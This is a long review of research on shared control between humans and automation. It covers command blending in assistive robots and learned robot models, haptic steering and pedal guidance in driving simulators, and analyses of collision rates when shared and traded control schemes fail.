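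Linear blending is a special case of this method, and it gives the right answer when each party has one best path and the alternatives get steadily worse on either side of it. Trautman proved that when either party has several separate good options, the blend is in general not the best choice by the combined measure of agreement, safety and efficiency. He also objects to schemes that guess the goal from the person's movements and then blend in the same movements, because this uses the same evidence twice.

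The proof concerns a measure that Trautman defined, and it does not show how much worse a blend would be in practice. He says he ran no experiments, but *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that other researchers have since applied his framework to wheelchairs. His method can also overrule the user. If she steers straight at an obstacle, it moves her to a safe path on one side. She would welcome that if she had misjudged a gap, but not if the obstacle was a desk she wanted to sit at.

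Other designs still blend commands but change when the blend applies. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained software to give the person more authority at decision points, such as an obstacle that can be passed on either side. In the pillar example, α would fall as the chair approached, and the user would choose the side. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes an earlier "minimal intervention" scheme that changes the person's command only when that command is leading to an unavoidable collision.

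### Planning when the goal is uncertain

Blending also works poorly before the goal is clear. If a person might be reaching for either of two mugs, a robot that helps only when its prediction is very likely to be right won't help yet, while one that helps at lower confidence may head for the wrong mug.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats shared control as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which some relevant fact is hidden, in this case the person's goal. The software keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it as the person moves. It then looks for the action that would leave the least work to do on average, weighting each goal by its probability.

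That often lets the robot help straight away. Suppose two mugs stand 40 cm ahead of its hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Moving the hand 10 cm straight ahead brings it 9.6 cm closer to both. Moving it 10 cm directly towards the left mug brings it 10 cm closer to that mug but only 8.5 cm closer to the other. If the person is equally likely to want either mug, moving straight ahead is better on average, so the robot can start before it knows which one they want.

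An exact solution takes too long to compute while the robot is moving. Hindsight optimisation is a shortcut that evaluates each action as if the person's goal would become known immediately afterwards. A robot that plans this way therefore never moves just to find out what the goal is.

In the user study, participants finished tasks faster and with less input than they did with a method that predicted one goal and blended towards it. But their opinions of the two systems were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

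### Trials with learned models

Researchers now use large pretrained models to generate the machine's commands in shared control. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. These models can attempt many tasks without being programmed for each one, but they often fail when objects are not where they were in training.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent trial. Fourteen able-bodied people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them also did two with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. They used a gamepad, watched through a webcam, and did not know which method was active. Whenever they left the gamepad alone, a model called π0.5 had full control. When they moved the stick, one method gave them full control, a second mixed their commands equally with the model's, and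 a third set the mixing weight α by how well the two sets of commands agreed. Participants rated their workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Person takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
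| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Blend by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, every combination of person and model clearly beat either one alone, and the best was the takeover method, which is traded control. In simulation, the equal blend did no better than the person alone. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task needed a long movement directly opposite to the model's, and an equal mix cancels out opposing movements. Successful trials on the real arm were slightly faster with the equal blend, taking 34.4 seconds compared with 37.8 for takeovers.

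The agreement-based method sets the model's share of authority to α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6·cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The model gets more than 99% when the commands point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and less than 1% when they are exactly opposed. This works well for stopping a robot that is heading for the wrong object, but it handles the pillar badly. If the person steers 45° to the left and the model 45° to the right, the robot goes straight ahead. If each steers only 30° off, the model gets 95% and the robot goes to the model's side. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both blends can run into obstacles this way, but note that users of the agreement-based one can back out by steering directly against the model.

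The results for people working alone partly reflect the test conditions. Each attempt was limited to 30 seconds in simulation and 50 on the real arm, and a webcam makes depth hard to judge. In a separate simulated test, tripling the time limit raised success under direct control from 47% of subtasks to 87%. When an expert worked in the same room as the real arm, direct control succeeded every time, compared with 98.3% for blending by agreement and 93.3% for the equal blend. The assistance seems to help most when people lack time, practice or a good view.

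*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the joystick command as evidence about the movement the person intends, and uses it to guide the model while the model is still generating its own movement, rather than averaging two finished commands. In principle, the result stays close to movements the model might have produced anyway, which should not include a path through the middle of an obstacle. The calculation is approximate, so this isn't guaranteed. The robot moves by itself most of the time and prompts the person for help just before it grasps or releases something, where such models tend to fail. The paper reports more success than the model achieved alone and less workload than direct control.

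*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the ordinary blending formula to train a robot. When the operator intervenes, the blended action moves the robot and also becomes training data, so a bad average could affect later behaviour too.

Better guesses about a person's goal can help without any blending. In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a person operated a mobile robot while several parallel runs of a vision-language model guessed the goal from what the person was doing. When enough runs agreed, the robot offered to take over, and if the person accepted, it finished that step alone. Thirteen people succeeded in 88.9% of tasks this way, compared with 76.4% under direct control. With two older ways of guessing the goal, they succeeded in only 40.3% and 45.0%, so poor guesses were considerably worse than no help.

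This is again traded control, and these trials show little sign that blending commands is better than taking turns. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two directly as people steered a simulated telepresence robot with a joystick, and found similar outcomes.

### Why some users want less help

Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with a 40-year-old man who has quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots. Assistance cut his task times by 16.9% in simulation and 15.5% on the real arm, and he succeeded at least as often as without it. He still ranked direct control first in both settings, while none of the 13 able-bodied people ranked it first on the real arm. He rated the workload of direct control on the real arm at 27.5, and that of the assisted methods at between 36.7 and 44.2.

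Skill probably explains much of the difference. Direct control was about half as much work for him as for the others, so the assistance could save him less effort. He had also had no training with the assisted methods and did not know which one was active, so each time he had to work out what the robot was doing. With one participant, it is impossible to separate his expertise from his disability or personal taste. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some also preferred to keep more control.

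HERB's users were divided too. When the target was easy and the robot's guess was right, half preferred the timid setting, and some said they felt more in control with it even though it was slightly slower. After seeing the robot make a mistake, users said they no longer trusted the aggressive setting and couldn't tell from the robot's movements whether its guess was right. A user who can't tell has to keep checking, and task times don't measure that effort.

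Experiments may also underestimate the value of control because they assign the goal in advance. At home, a person may change her mind halfway to the cupboard, or have a reason for moving slowly around a glass. Users who prefer less help may be judging correctly that they need this freedom. Their preference may also come partly from a sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself.

### When the hand feels nothing

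When software blends a user's joystick commands with its own, the joystick stays wherever she holds it, so she can detect a correction only by watching the machine. Two airline pilots have a similar difficulty when the aircraft adds their sidestick inputs together.

Changes in α are especially hard for a driver to interpret. Suppose the driver of a steer-by-wire car turns the steering wheel far enough to command 10° at the road wheels, while the software commands 0°. With α at 0.2, the road wheels turn 8°. If α then rises to 0.6, they drop to 4° although her hands haven't moved. She might blame a slippery road and turn further, until she is commanding 20° and getting 8° again. When α returns to 0.2, the road wheels swing to 16°, twice what she wanted. Blending can therefore cause much the same jolt as a takeover, even though it involves no takeover in the usual sense.

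A motor that switches off at a threshold can cause a similar jolt, but the driver at least feels that she is pulling against something. She also can't always overrule a blend by pushing harder. If both commands have the same maximum and α is above 0.5, even a full push on the joystick can't reverse a full command from the software.

Some of HERB's users did not notice that they had lost control. They followed the robot's movements and believed it was matching theirs very well. That was harmless, even pleasant, while the robot did what they intended, but they would have had no warning if it had started doing something else.

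A screen can supply some of the missing information by showing users what the robot has guessed. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, 2025) describes a robot arm that guesses the user's target from a camera near its gripper and blends its commands with the user's. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people each used the arm under three conditions that differed only in how they learned its guess: from boxes drawn around objects on a tablet, from speech, or not at all. When people could see or hear the guess, it matched their real goal more often and they made fewer corrections. Only 8% preferred having no information about the guess when putting groceries on shelves, and 4% when sorting recycling from a cluttered table.

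People did not always prefer more information. For the shelves, 52% preferred a display of every candidate object with its confidence score. For the more complicated recycling task, 48% preferred a single box around the robot's best guess, and only 16% wanted the full display.

Belsare and colleagues did not test a joystick that pushes back, so their results can't show whether feeling the correction would work as well as seeing the robot's guess. Users can identify the robot's target from a box around a bottle, but the box doesn't show how much of the movement is their own. A force lets them feel how strongly the automation opposes their input, though the reason remains unclear. Drivers in the obstacle experiment by Vreugdenhil and colleagues preferred having both kinds of feedback.

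## Simulator experiments on ordinary driving with a guiding wheel or pedal

Most of the evidence on guiding forces in cars comes from people driving on an empty simulated road, with automation that works as intended. A guiding wheel usually keeps them closer to the middle of the lane, and they report less effort. They are often only a few centimetres closer, though, and in one experiment drivers used the guidance to drive faster.

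### Keeping to the lane

In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie had 11 people follow a yellow line down the middle of a winding road at 15 mph. They drove with the 2005 steering wheel that had the moving "home" angle. Its motor pulled like a light spring and never exerted more than 0.82 N·m, which a driver can easily resist with one arm. Thirty orange cylinders stood on the line, and the driver had to steer around each one because the automation could not detect them.

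Guidance cut drivers' typical distance from the line by 30%. In a second pair of runs, the screen stayed blank unless drivers pressed a key for a one-second glimpse. With guidance they asked for 29% fewer glimpses, and their error was still 41% smaller. In a third pair they also had to say which of three loudspeakers had sounded, and guidance made their answers 18 milliseconds faster but no more accurate. Even at motorway speed, a car travels only half a metre in 18 milliseconds. The difference in response time is also fragile, because Griffiths and Gillespie tried several ways of trimming the slowest responses and chose the one that gave the most statistical power.

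The figures for following the line exclude the three seconds around each obstacle, when guidance made collisions more common. In the first pair of runs, drivers hit 0.57% of obstacles without guidance (about two of 330) and 2.8% with it (about nine of 330). With the screen mostly blank, guidance raised the rate from 1.8% to 6.4%. The spring force that helped drivers follow the line also pulled the car towards any obstacle on it.

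Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing control with haptics*, compared drivers steering alone, drivers steering with guiding forces from a motor, and the motor steering with nobody holding the wheel. De Winter and colleagues report that the car strayed least when driver and motor steered together. Abbink concludes that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. But the motor steered rather poorly by itself because its forces were small, and a system designed to drive unaided would have used more torque.

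A 2015 experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues, which de Winter also cites, gives a better idea of what each party contributes. Thirty-two drivers tried five versions of a steering wheel on a lane 3.6 metres wide, at a fixed 100 km/h. Two versions guided continuously, one with twice the torque of the other. Two more used bandwidth guidance, which does nothing until the car is heading more than half a metre from the lane centre. One of these stopped pushing as soon as the car was back within that limit, and the other continued until it was nearly central. The figures are average distances from the lane centre:

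| Guidance | Driver holding the wheel | Nobody holding the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 cm | – |
| Bandwidth, stops at the limit | 21.2 cm | 48.6 cm |
| Bandwidth, continues to the centre | 18.5 cm | 33.2 cm |
| Continuous | 16.3 cm | 28.8 cm |
| Continuous, double strength | 14.4 cm | 15.8 cm |

With ordinary continuous guidance, the driver and motor together did better than either alone. With guidance twice as strong, the motor alone did better than the unaided driver, and adding a driver improved the motor's result by only 1.4 cm. The apparent benefit of combining the two therefore depends largely on how strong the designer makes the motor.

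For safety, the largest errors matter more than the average. Unaided drivers strayed 77 cm at worst, compared with 55 to 60 cm for all four guided versions. The simpler bandwidth version achieved this although its drivers were beyond the half-metre limit only 2.8% of the time. Continuous guidance was not clearly better at preventing large errors, but drivers found it more satisfying than the simpler bandwidth version, whose on-off pushes annoyed some of them.

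The study with the narrowest road found the smallest gain in average position. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) had 24 people drive a car 1.8 metres wide down a lane 2.2 metres wide, between rows of cones. Continuous guidance reduced their average distance from the centre from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. Because the car had only 20 cm to spare on each side, this small change cut the share of time they spent outside the lane from 7.2% to 3.4%.

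### Following the car in front

A haptic accelerator pedal pushes back harder, or becomes stiffer, as the gap to the car ahead closes. If the driver yields to the pedal, the car slows down. Abbink and colleagues developed a pedal with both kinds of feedback as an alternative to adaptive cruise control. Researchers often judge these pedals by how much the time gap to the car ahead varies, since a steady gap suggests careful following.

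The evidence that pedals help drivers follow the car in front more steadily is weak. De Winter cites a 2008 study by Mulder and colleagues as an example of a modest improvement, but he reports a standard deviation of 0.23 seconds with the pedal and 0.20 without it, which would mean slightly less steady following with the pedal. Other researchers have cited the same study as showing that the pedal kept the distance steadier, so he may have swapped the two figures.

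*A Two-Dimensional Weighting Function for a Driver Assistance System* (De Winter, Mulder and colleagues, 2008) tested haptic pedals in a simulator where other cars cut in ahead. Conventional haptic pedals respond only to the nearest car in front, so the force can jump when a new one appears. The new design smoothed the force by weighting the influence of several cars. The standard deviation of the time gap was between 0.49 and 0.55 seconds with feedback and 0.48 without, so the pedals did not make the gap steadier and may have made it slightly less steady.

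A guiding pedal might have benefits other than a steadier gap. Abbink says his laboratory's version reduced effort and increased the distance drivers kept from the car ahead, though a driver can leave a longer gap and still let it vary more.

### What a few centimetres are worth

De Winter thinks these gains are too small to justify shared control. They also occur in tasks that machines already do better than people. Adaptive cruise control can hold a nearly constant gap to the car ahead, and in one vehicle test an automatic controller that followed magnets buried in the road kept its lane more accurately than a human driver. He argues that if accuracy were the aim, the driver would not need to be involved in steering.

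Abbink agrees that accuracy is not the main aim. In his view, small gains in comfort and safety give drivers a reason to keep steering, so that they are ready when the automation reaches its limits. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that lane position, which most of the experiments measure, doesn't test his main claim. A one-centimetre improvement in lane position on an empty road is little evidence that a driver will notice when the software has misread a lane marking.

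Ordinary driving can at least show whether people stay mentally engaged, but the results are ambiguous. In the 2015 experiment, drivers rated their workload at 35 out of 100 without guidance, 28 with continuous guidance and 24 with the double-strength version. On Melman's narrow road, the rating fell from 48 to 33. A driver with less to do might turn the spare attention to traffic or might stop paying attention.

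Petermeijer's drivers also had to press a button whenever a red square appeared in the scene. They took 0.62 seconds to respond without guidance, 0.61 with ordinary continuous guidance and 0.62 at double strength. Guidance therefore had no clear effect on their attention to the scene, although a red square is much easier to notice than a developing hazard. At double strength, some drivers resisted the motor and others almost let go of the wheel, so a moving wheel did not keep everyone steering.

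Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, finds it plausible that physical involvement keeps drivers engaged, but sees little evidence for it. He suggests that someone who uses such a system for a long time might be "physically engaged (hands-on) but mentally distracted (mind-off)". Workload also does not always fall in production cars. De Winter cites a study in which drivers had a higher workload with Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving manually. He attributes this partly to the status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings.

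### Driving faster

Experiments with guiding wheels usually fix the car's speed, so drivers can't change speed in response to the guidance as they might on a real road. Melman and colleagues let drivers choose their speed. The average was 105.7 km/h without guidance and 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance, an increase of about 7%. A car at the higher speed has 15% more kinetic energy in a crash. Drivers also spent more of their time above 125 km/h, 23.8% with continuous guidance compared with 9.8% without it.

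Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. A driver who finds a task easier or less risky may use some of the extra margin to drive faster, much as ships' crews sailed faster once they had radar. Drivers in Melman's experiment used only part of it. They drove faster, but by one measure they were also safer, because the car was typically 1.9 seconds from crossing the edge of the lane, compared with 1.3 seconds in unaided driving.

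The extra speed becomes dangerous when the guidance fails or the road changes unexpectedly. Melman and colleagues ended the course with a sharp bend that the car could not take above about 125 km/h. The two worst departures, of 1.4 and 0.6 metres, came from drivers with continuous guidance, who entered the bend at 135 and 117 km/h. Overall, the groups of runs did not differ significantly in that bend, so these two cases illustrate the risk but do not show how large it is.

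As a remedy, they also tested a guiding torque that was normal up to 125 km/h, then faded steadily to zero at 130 km/h. With this version drivers averaged 106.4 km/h, almost the same as without guidance, and stayed in the lane as well as they did with continuous guidance. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never went fast enough during the test to feel the torque fade. But they had felt it in a practice run and the experimenter had explained it, so expecting to lose the help seems to have been enough to keep their speed down. Bandwidth guidance also didn't increase speed significantly, with drivers averaging 108.3 km/h.

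Withdrawing steering help from someone who is already driving too fast is an awkward way to discourage speeding, and Melman and colleagues question whether it would be acceptable in real traffic. De Winter would use a speed limiter instead. A car can limit its speed and still share the steering with the driver.

Not every study has found that drivers speed up with guidance. Melman and colleagues describe an experiment by Mars and colleagues in which 12 people drove with guidance and another 12 without, and the two groups' speeds did not differ significantly. People's normal speeds vary so much that a comparison between two groups this small could easily miss an effect of 7 or 8 km/h. Melman's drivers each tried every version, which removes that problem. But their lane was narrow and a red dot appeared on the screen for every cone they hit, which made the benefit of guidance unusually obvious.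 Drivers on a normal road might not notice the help as much, or speed up as much in response.

### When guidance stops

People adapt their movements to a force they expect, and they briefly keep compensating for it after it stops. In laboratory studies of motor learning, a person reaches for a target while a robot pushes on their hand. If the robot stops pushing without warning, the hand goes off course, which researchers call an after-effect.

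Petermeijer and colleagues tested whether steering guidance has an after-effect. Near the end of each guided run, they switched the guidance off without warning 41 metres before a right-hand bend, about a second and a half at 100 km/h. In that bend, drivers strayed up to 56 cm from the lane centre after ordinary continuous guidance and 68 cm after the double-strength version, compared with 46 cm when the same drivers did a run without any guidance. Only the double-strength result was clearly worse than unaided driving. In an identical bend earlier in the run, with the guidance working, drivers had strayed no more than 34 cm with ordinary guidance and 27 cm with double-strength guidance. Bandwidth guidance left no measurable after-effect, and most drivers could not have noticed that it was off.

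Melman and colleagues later described these after-effects as dangerous steering oscillations, but in 2015 Petermeijer and colleagues considered them less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. They noted that drivers who lost the double-strength guidance came within 3.7 seconds of crossing the lane edge, while unaided drivers had come within 2.4 seconds earlier in the run. The comparison is uneven because the worst moment in over six minutes of driving will usually be worse than the worst moment in a single bend. In the same bend, the unaided drivers came no closer than 5.2 seconds.

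Some of the swerve may have been mechanical. Drivers who had been pushing against the continuous guidance just before it stopped tended to veer towards the inside of the bend, presumably because the resistance had suddenly gone, while those who had let the motor steer tended to veer towards the outside. A designer could reduce both errors by fading out the torque or warning the driver, but only when the system can detect in advance that it is about to stop.

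### Learning and keeping the skill

An after-effect lasts a few seconds, but losing steering skill would take much longer. De Winter's concern about skill is based on the guidance hypothesis, the idea that physically guiding someone's movements makes them rely on the guidance and learn less. He quotes a 2010 summary by Marchal-Crespo and colleagues, who concluded that such guidance doesn't aid motor learning and may hamper it. He adds that drivers with a guiding wheel might lose more skill than those with traded control, because they keep switching between cars that feel different.

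Abbink expects the opposite, because a driver who shares control keeps practising. De Winter rightly calls this speculative, but his own prediction is speculative too. The guidance hypothesis is about people learning a skill, and most people who buy a new car already know how to steer. It is a more serious worry for people who learn to drive with guidance, because they may never learn to drive without it.

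Experiments on forgetting are mildly reassuring about experienced drivers. In 1958 Ammons and colleagues trained people for one or eight hours to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead. When some of them returned one or two years later, they performed worse than before for about 15 minutes and then recovered. A driver who shares control would presumably forget less than people who had stopped practising. But a driver who has to take over within seconds would not have 15 minutes to relearn.

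Researchers have also studied using guiding forces to teach skills. The timing of the feedback seems to matter. In a 2011 experiment, de Groot and colleagues made the driver's seat vibrate whenever the car was more than half a metre from the lane centre. In a later test without vibration, people who had trained this way kept their lane better than those who had trained without it. This isn't shared control, because a vibrating seat doesn't steer. Learners had to correct every error themselves and could drive without interference the rest of the time. Bandwidth guidance, which acts only when the error exceeds a set limit, preserves more of that practice than a wheel that steers continuously.

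### Minutes in a simulator and months on the road

Melman's drivers spent about 13 minutes with each version of the wheel, including practice. Petermeijer's spent about seven, and Griffiths and Gillespie's drove for about five minutes per run. A commuter would drive longer than that on the first day with a new car. Many of Melman's 24 drivers came from a technical university, and 21 had heard of Google's driverless car, so they may have understood the guidance better than most buyers would.

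Later research has similar limits. In *A review of shared control in automated vehicles*, Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues examined 20 studies with human drivers published between 2017 and August 2022. The studies had 15 participants on average, nearly all took place in simulators, and they rarely included drivers over 60. Only 35% measured safety objectively, and just one compared shared control with traded control.

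A simulator can show which of two steering wheels works better, even if the numbers don't carry over to the road. Melman and colleagues cite a study in which lane-keeping differed considerably between simulators and a real car, but distracting tasks had similar effects in all of them. Results about speed are harder to transfer, because nobody in a simulator can get hurt and drivers tend to misjudge how fast they are going.

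More simulator sessions of this length would not show what happens over months. Trust in driver assistance develops over weeks or longer, and Melman and colleagues think the increase in speed could grow as trust does. In the two-day experiment by Mars and colleagues, people drove faster as they gained experience. But familiarity can also make people more careful. In a 2012 survey of drivers with adaptive cruise control, those who had owned it longer knew more about its limitations. The same could happen with a guiding wheel, or drivers could come to rely on it so much that the after-effects get worse.

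## Experiments that compare sharing with handover when one side fails

The main argument for shared control is that a driver who keeps steering will catch the automation's mistakes sooner than one who only supervises it. To test this, researchers have to cause a failure and compare people who were sharing control with people who were trading it. As of 2022, de Winter and colleagues knew of only a few experiments that compared the two directly, although several others come close.

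### A sensor failure before a curve

In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues that advocates of shared control often cite, the automation's sensors failed without warning just before a curve, leaving the driver to steer alone. According to de Winter and colleagues, the drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had been supervising the automation left the road. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) found in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that drivers reacted faster to silent failures with shared control than with traded control.

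The failure before the curve was easy to handle under shared control, however, because the automation stopped and the motor no longer pushed the wheel. Drivers who were already steering only had to turn it further. The 2008 result therefore provides little evidence about software that keeps steering the wrong way, as in the motorcycle example.

De Winter objects that the scenario combines drivers who misunderstand the system with a total loss of sensing at the worst possible moment. He expects this combination to be rare and engineers to remove its causes as investigators study each crash. If he is right, the result would seldom matter on the road, but supervising would still have this weakness.

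### Obstacles that only one party can detect

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested failures by both the driver and the automation. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a winding road with ten obstacles on its centre line. Obstacles came into view 40 metres ahead, about four seconds away. In each run the driver could not see two of the ten, the automation could not detect another two, and both could detect the remaining six.

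The drivers tried three schemes. With shared control, driver and motor steered together throughout. With the autopilot, the same motor at the same settings steered alone until the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over. With automatic intervention, the driver steered alone until the software predicted a collision and a stiffer motor turned the wheel. The researchers meant this as a complete transfer of control, but the driver's hands were still on the wheel and she could resist the motor.

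| Who could detect the obstacle | Hits, shared control | Hits, autopilot | Hits, automatic intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Automation only | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Driver only | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| All obstacles | 6 of 330 (1.8%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

The overall difference between the three schemes was not significant (p = 0.398). If all three were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. The totals alone therefore don't establish Bhardwaj and colleagues' conclusion that shared control gave the best overall performance.

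The clear effect is that drivers with automatic intervention hit the obstacle 19 times when they could not see it. They saw an empty road, felt the wheel turn, and often resisted. Under shared control and the autopilot, the motor was already steering when the obstacle came up, and drivers mostly let it continue. Both schemes did significantly better than automatic intervention in this condition, and they performed almost equally well.

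The main claim for shared control concerns the obstacles that only the driver could see, where the driver had to make up for the automation's mistake. Drivers hit two of these with shared control and one with the autopilot. But with shared control they began to swerve earlier, on average 9.7 metres before the obstacle rather than 8.3, a difference of about 0.14 seconds at that speed. They also strayed less from the centre line as they went round, typically by 2.87 metres rather than 3.15. With automatic intervention they hit none of these obstacles, presumably because they were already driving for themselves.

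Adding a second party also caused a few collisions. People driving alone avoided every obstacle they could see, and so did the automation, but together they hit 9 of the 594 that both could detect.

The experiment probably favored the autopilot, because a fair test of supervision needs failures that people don't expect. Each side missed a fifth of the obstacles, the researchers had warned the drivers about this, and a new obstacle appeared every few seconds, so nobody's attention had time to drift. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked later in an emergency when their automation had always worked than when it had worked only half the time.

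### Emergencies with a second to spare

In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) told 48 drivers that the automation would always help them avoid obstacles, let it do so eight times, and then made it fail once.

The drivers steered manually at a fixed 60 km/h until a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came into the lane about one second ahead. The automation then swerved left. For 16 drivers, the software disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels during the swerve, so they could feel the motor but not steer the car. The other 32 shared control with either a stiff motor (0.32 N·m per degree) or a light one (0.10). Even the light motor was about four times as stiff as the firmest setting in Zwaan and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment.

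At the end, half of each group met an obstacle and got no help. For the other half, the car swerved towards oncoming traffic although its lane was clear.

| What the automation did | Hits, wheel disconnected | Hits, stiff sharing | Hits, light sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Swerved for no reason | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

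When the automation was right, the driver's steering interfered with it, and a stiffer motor reduced the harm. When the automation swerved for no reason, the stiff motor was nearly as bad as a disconnected wheel. Drivers with the stiff motor said they had recognised the mistake but couldn't overpower the motor in time. Both differences between light and stiff sharing were statistically significant.

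The differences between the three groups were not significant when the automation did nothing. The motor never switched on, so all three groups were steering by themselves, and any real difference between them would have come from what the earlier trials had taught them to expect. Several drivers who had got used to a disconnected wheel said they had relied on the automation and reacted late or not at all.

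These cases also suggest that the light motor helped little. Drivers in that group hit 25% of obstacles with no assistance and 23% when the assistance worked as intended. The comparison is rough because the 25% figure comes from only eight people and the experiment had no group that drove without automation throughout.

After the swerve, drivers whose wheel had been disconnected took back control about as quickly as those who had been sharing it, although disconnection was expected to slow them.

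Hesse, Schieben and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found a starker trade-off in a real car. For *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, they had 45 people drive round a test track at 50 km/h until an obstacle appeared, too close to avoid by braking. Fifteen drivers had no help, and for another 15 a motor turned the steering wheel but they could resist it. All 30 hit the obstacle. For the last 15, the car ignored the steering wheel for half a second while it swerved, and only one driver hit the obstacle.

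The researchers then triggered the same kind of swerve at 30 km/h with no obstacle. All 15 drivers who could resist the motor kept the car within 0.85 metres of its line. None of the drivers with a disconnected wheel did, and their cars moved 1.82 metres sideways on average.

A more powerful motor is only a partial answer, because it can still fail to prevent a crash and can push drivers out of their lane when it steers by mistake. In an earlier simulator experiment by Hesse and colleagues, the motor pushed with up to 9.9 N·m, several times what drivers feel from lane-keeping guidance. Eighteen of the 30 drivers who had this help still hit the vehicle in front, as did all ten who had no help. When the motor swerved by mistake, 20 of the 30 left their lane.

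The same contrast appeared in a simulator experiment on keeping cars from leaving the road in an emergency. Guiding forces on the steering wheel changed how hard drivers pulled on it but had no significant effect on its angle or the car's path, and did not prevent road departures. A steer-by-wire system that could steer independently of the wheel did prevent them, and drivers tended to find it less work. However, it led drivers to steer inadvertently, and some hit pylons as a result.

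### De Winter's collision calculation

De Winter used the 48-driver study to estimate which scheme would cause fewer collisions overall. He supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and swerves into traffic in the other 1%. Applying the hit rates from the study to 1,000 emergencies gives:

- wheel disconnected: 990 × 0/128 + 10 × 8/8 = 10 collisions
- stiff sharing: 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 = 55 collisions
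- light sharing: 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 = 228 collisions

Failures are so rare in this example that they barely affect the number of collisions. Nearly all the collisions with shared control happen because drivers interfere with automation that is acting correctly. De Winter adds that automation alone would still cause the fewest collisions if it were right only 75% of the time. This is correct, but the margin is small, as the third row below shows.

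| Assumed behaviour of the automation | Wheel disconnected | Stiff sharing | Light sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% correct, 1% false swerves | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 99% correct, 1% no response | 8 | 51 | 227 |
| 75% correct, 25% false swerves | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 75% correct, 25% no response | 188 | 160 | 232 |

Let r be the share of emergencies that the automation handles correctly. The collision rate is 1 − r with the wheel disconnected and 0.227r + 0.375(1 − r) with light sharing. The two rates are equal when r is about 0.73. Light sharing is safer below that value, and disconnecting the wheel is safer above it. On these figures, stiff sharing is never the safest of the three.

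De Winter left out the cases in which the automation does nothing. If all failures were of that kind, stiff sharing would be safer than automation alone whenever reliability was below 84%, so his claim about 75% would not hold. If both kinds of failure were equally common, the threshold would be 80%. The omission favours his argument, but a car that mishandles one emergency in five should not be sold, and at 99% reliability the omission makes almost no difference.

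The way he counts false swerves is a more serious problem. In the experiment they happened when there was no obstacle, so they were not failed responses to an emergency. On real roads, false swerves would happen during the thousands of hours of ordinary driving between emergencies. A system could handle every emergency perfectly and still swerve for no reason fairly often compared with how often it is needed.

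Suppose the automation is always right in a genuine emergency but also makes k false swerves for each genuine emergency. There are then k collisions per emergency with the wheel disconnected and 0.227 + 0.375k with light sharing. These are equal when k is about 0.36, so light sharing is safer if there are more than about 36 false swerves for every 100 genuine emergencies.

In an invented example, a car needs an emergency swerve once every million kilometres and makes a false one every two million. Its k is 0.5, even though false swerves are rare. Over 1,000 emergencies, the disconnected wheel leads to 500 collisions and light sharing to 414. De Winter's example amounts to about one false swerve for every 99 genuine emergencies, or one every 99 million kilometres for this car. He may be right that engineers can achieve that, but 99% reliability in emergencies doesn't establish it.

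The German test-track results are more favourable to the disconnected wheel. If every false swerve that drivers failed to control counts as a collision, the disconnected wheel still results in fewer collisions overall until there are 93 false swerves per 100 emergencies. This assumption overstates the collisions that false swerves cause, since a car that leaves its lane often hits nothing.

All these break-even points are rough. Light sharing's 3 hits in 8 false swerves are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 76%. The correct swerves were also perfect by design, because the simulation gave the automation each obstacle's exact position. Real sensors would provide less exact information.

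Abbink excludes emergency systems on the grounds that they do things beyond drivers' abilities. De Winter calls this a "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which protects a general claim by disqualifying its counterexamples. The 48-driver study gives De Winter some support, because drivers who got no help still avoided 12 of 24 obstacles, so swerving in time was hard but possible.

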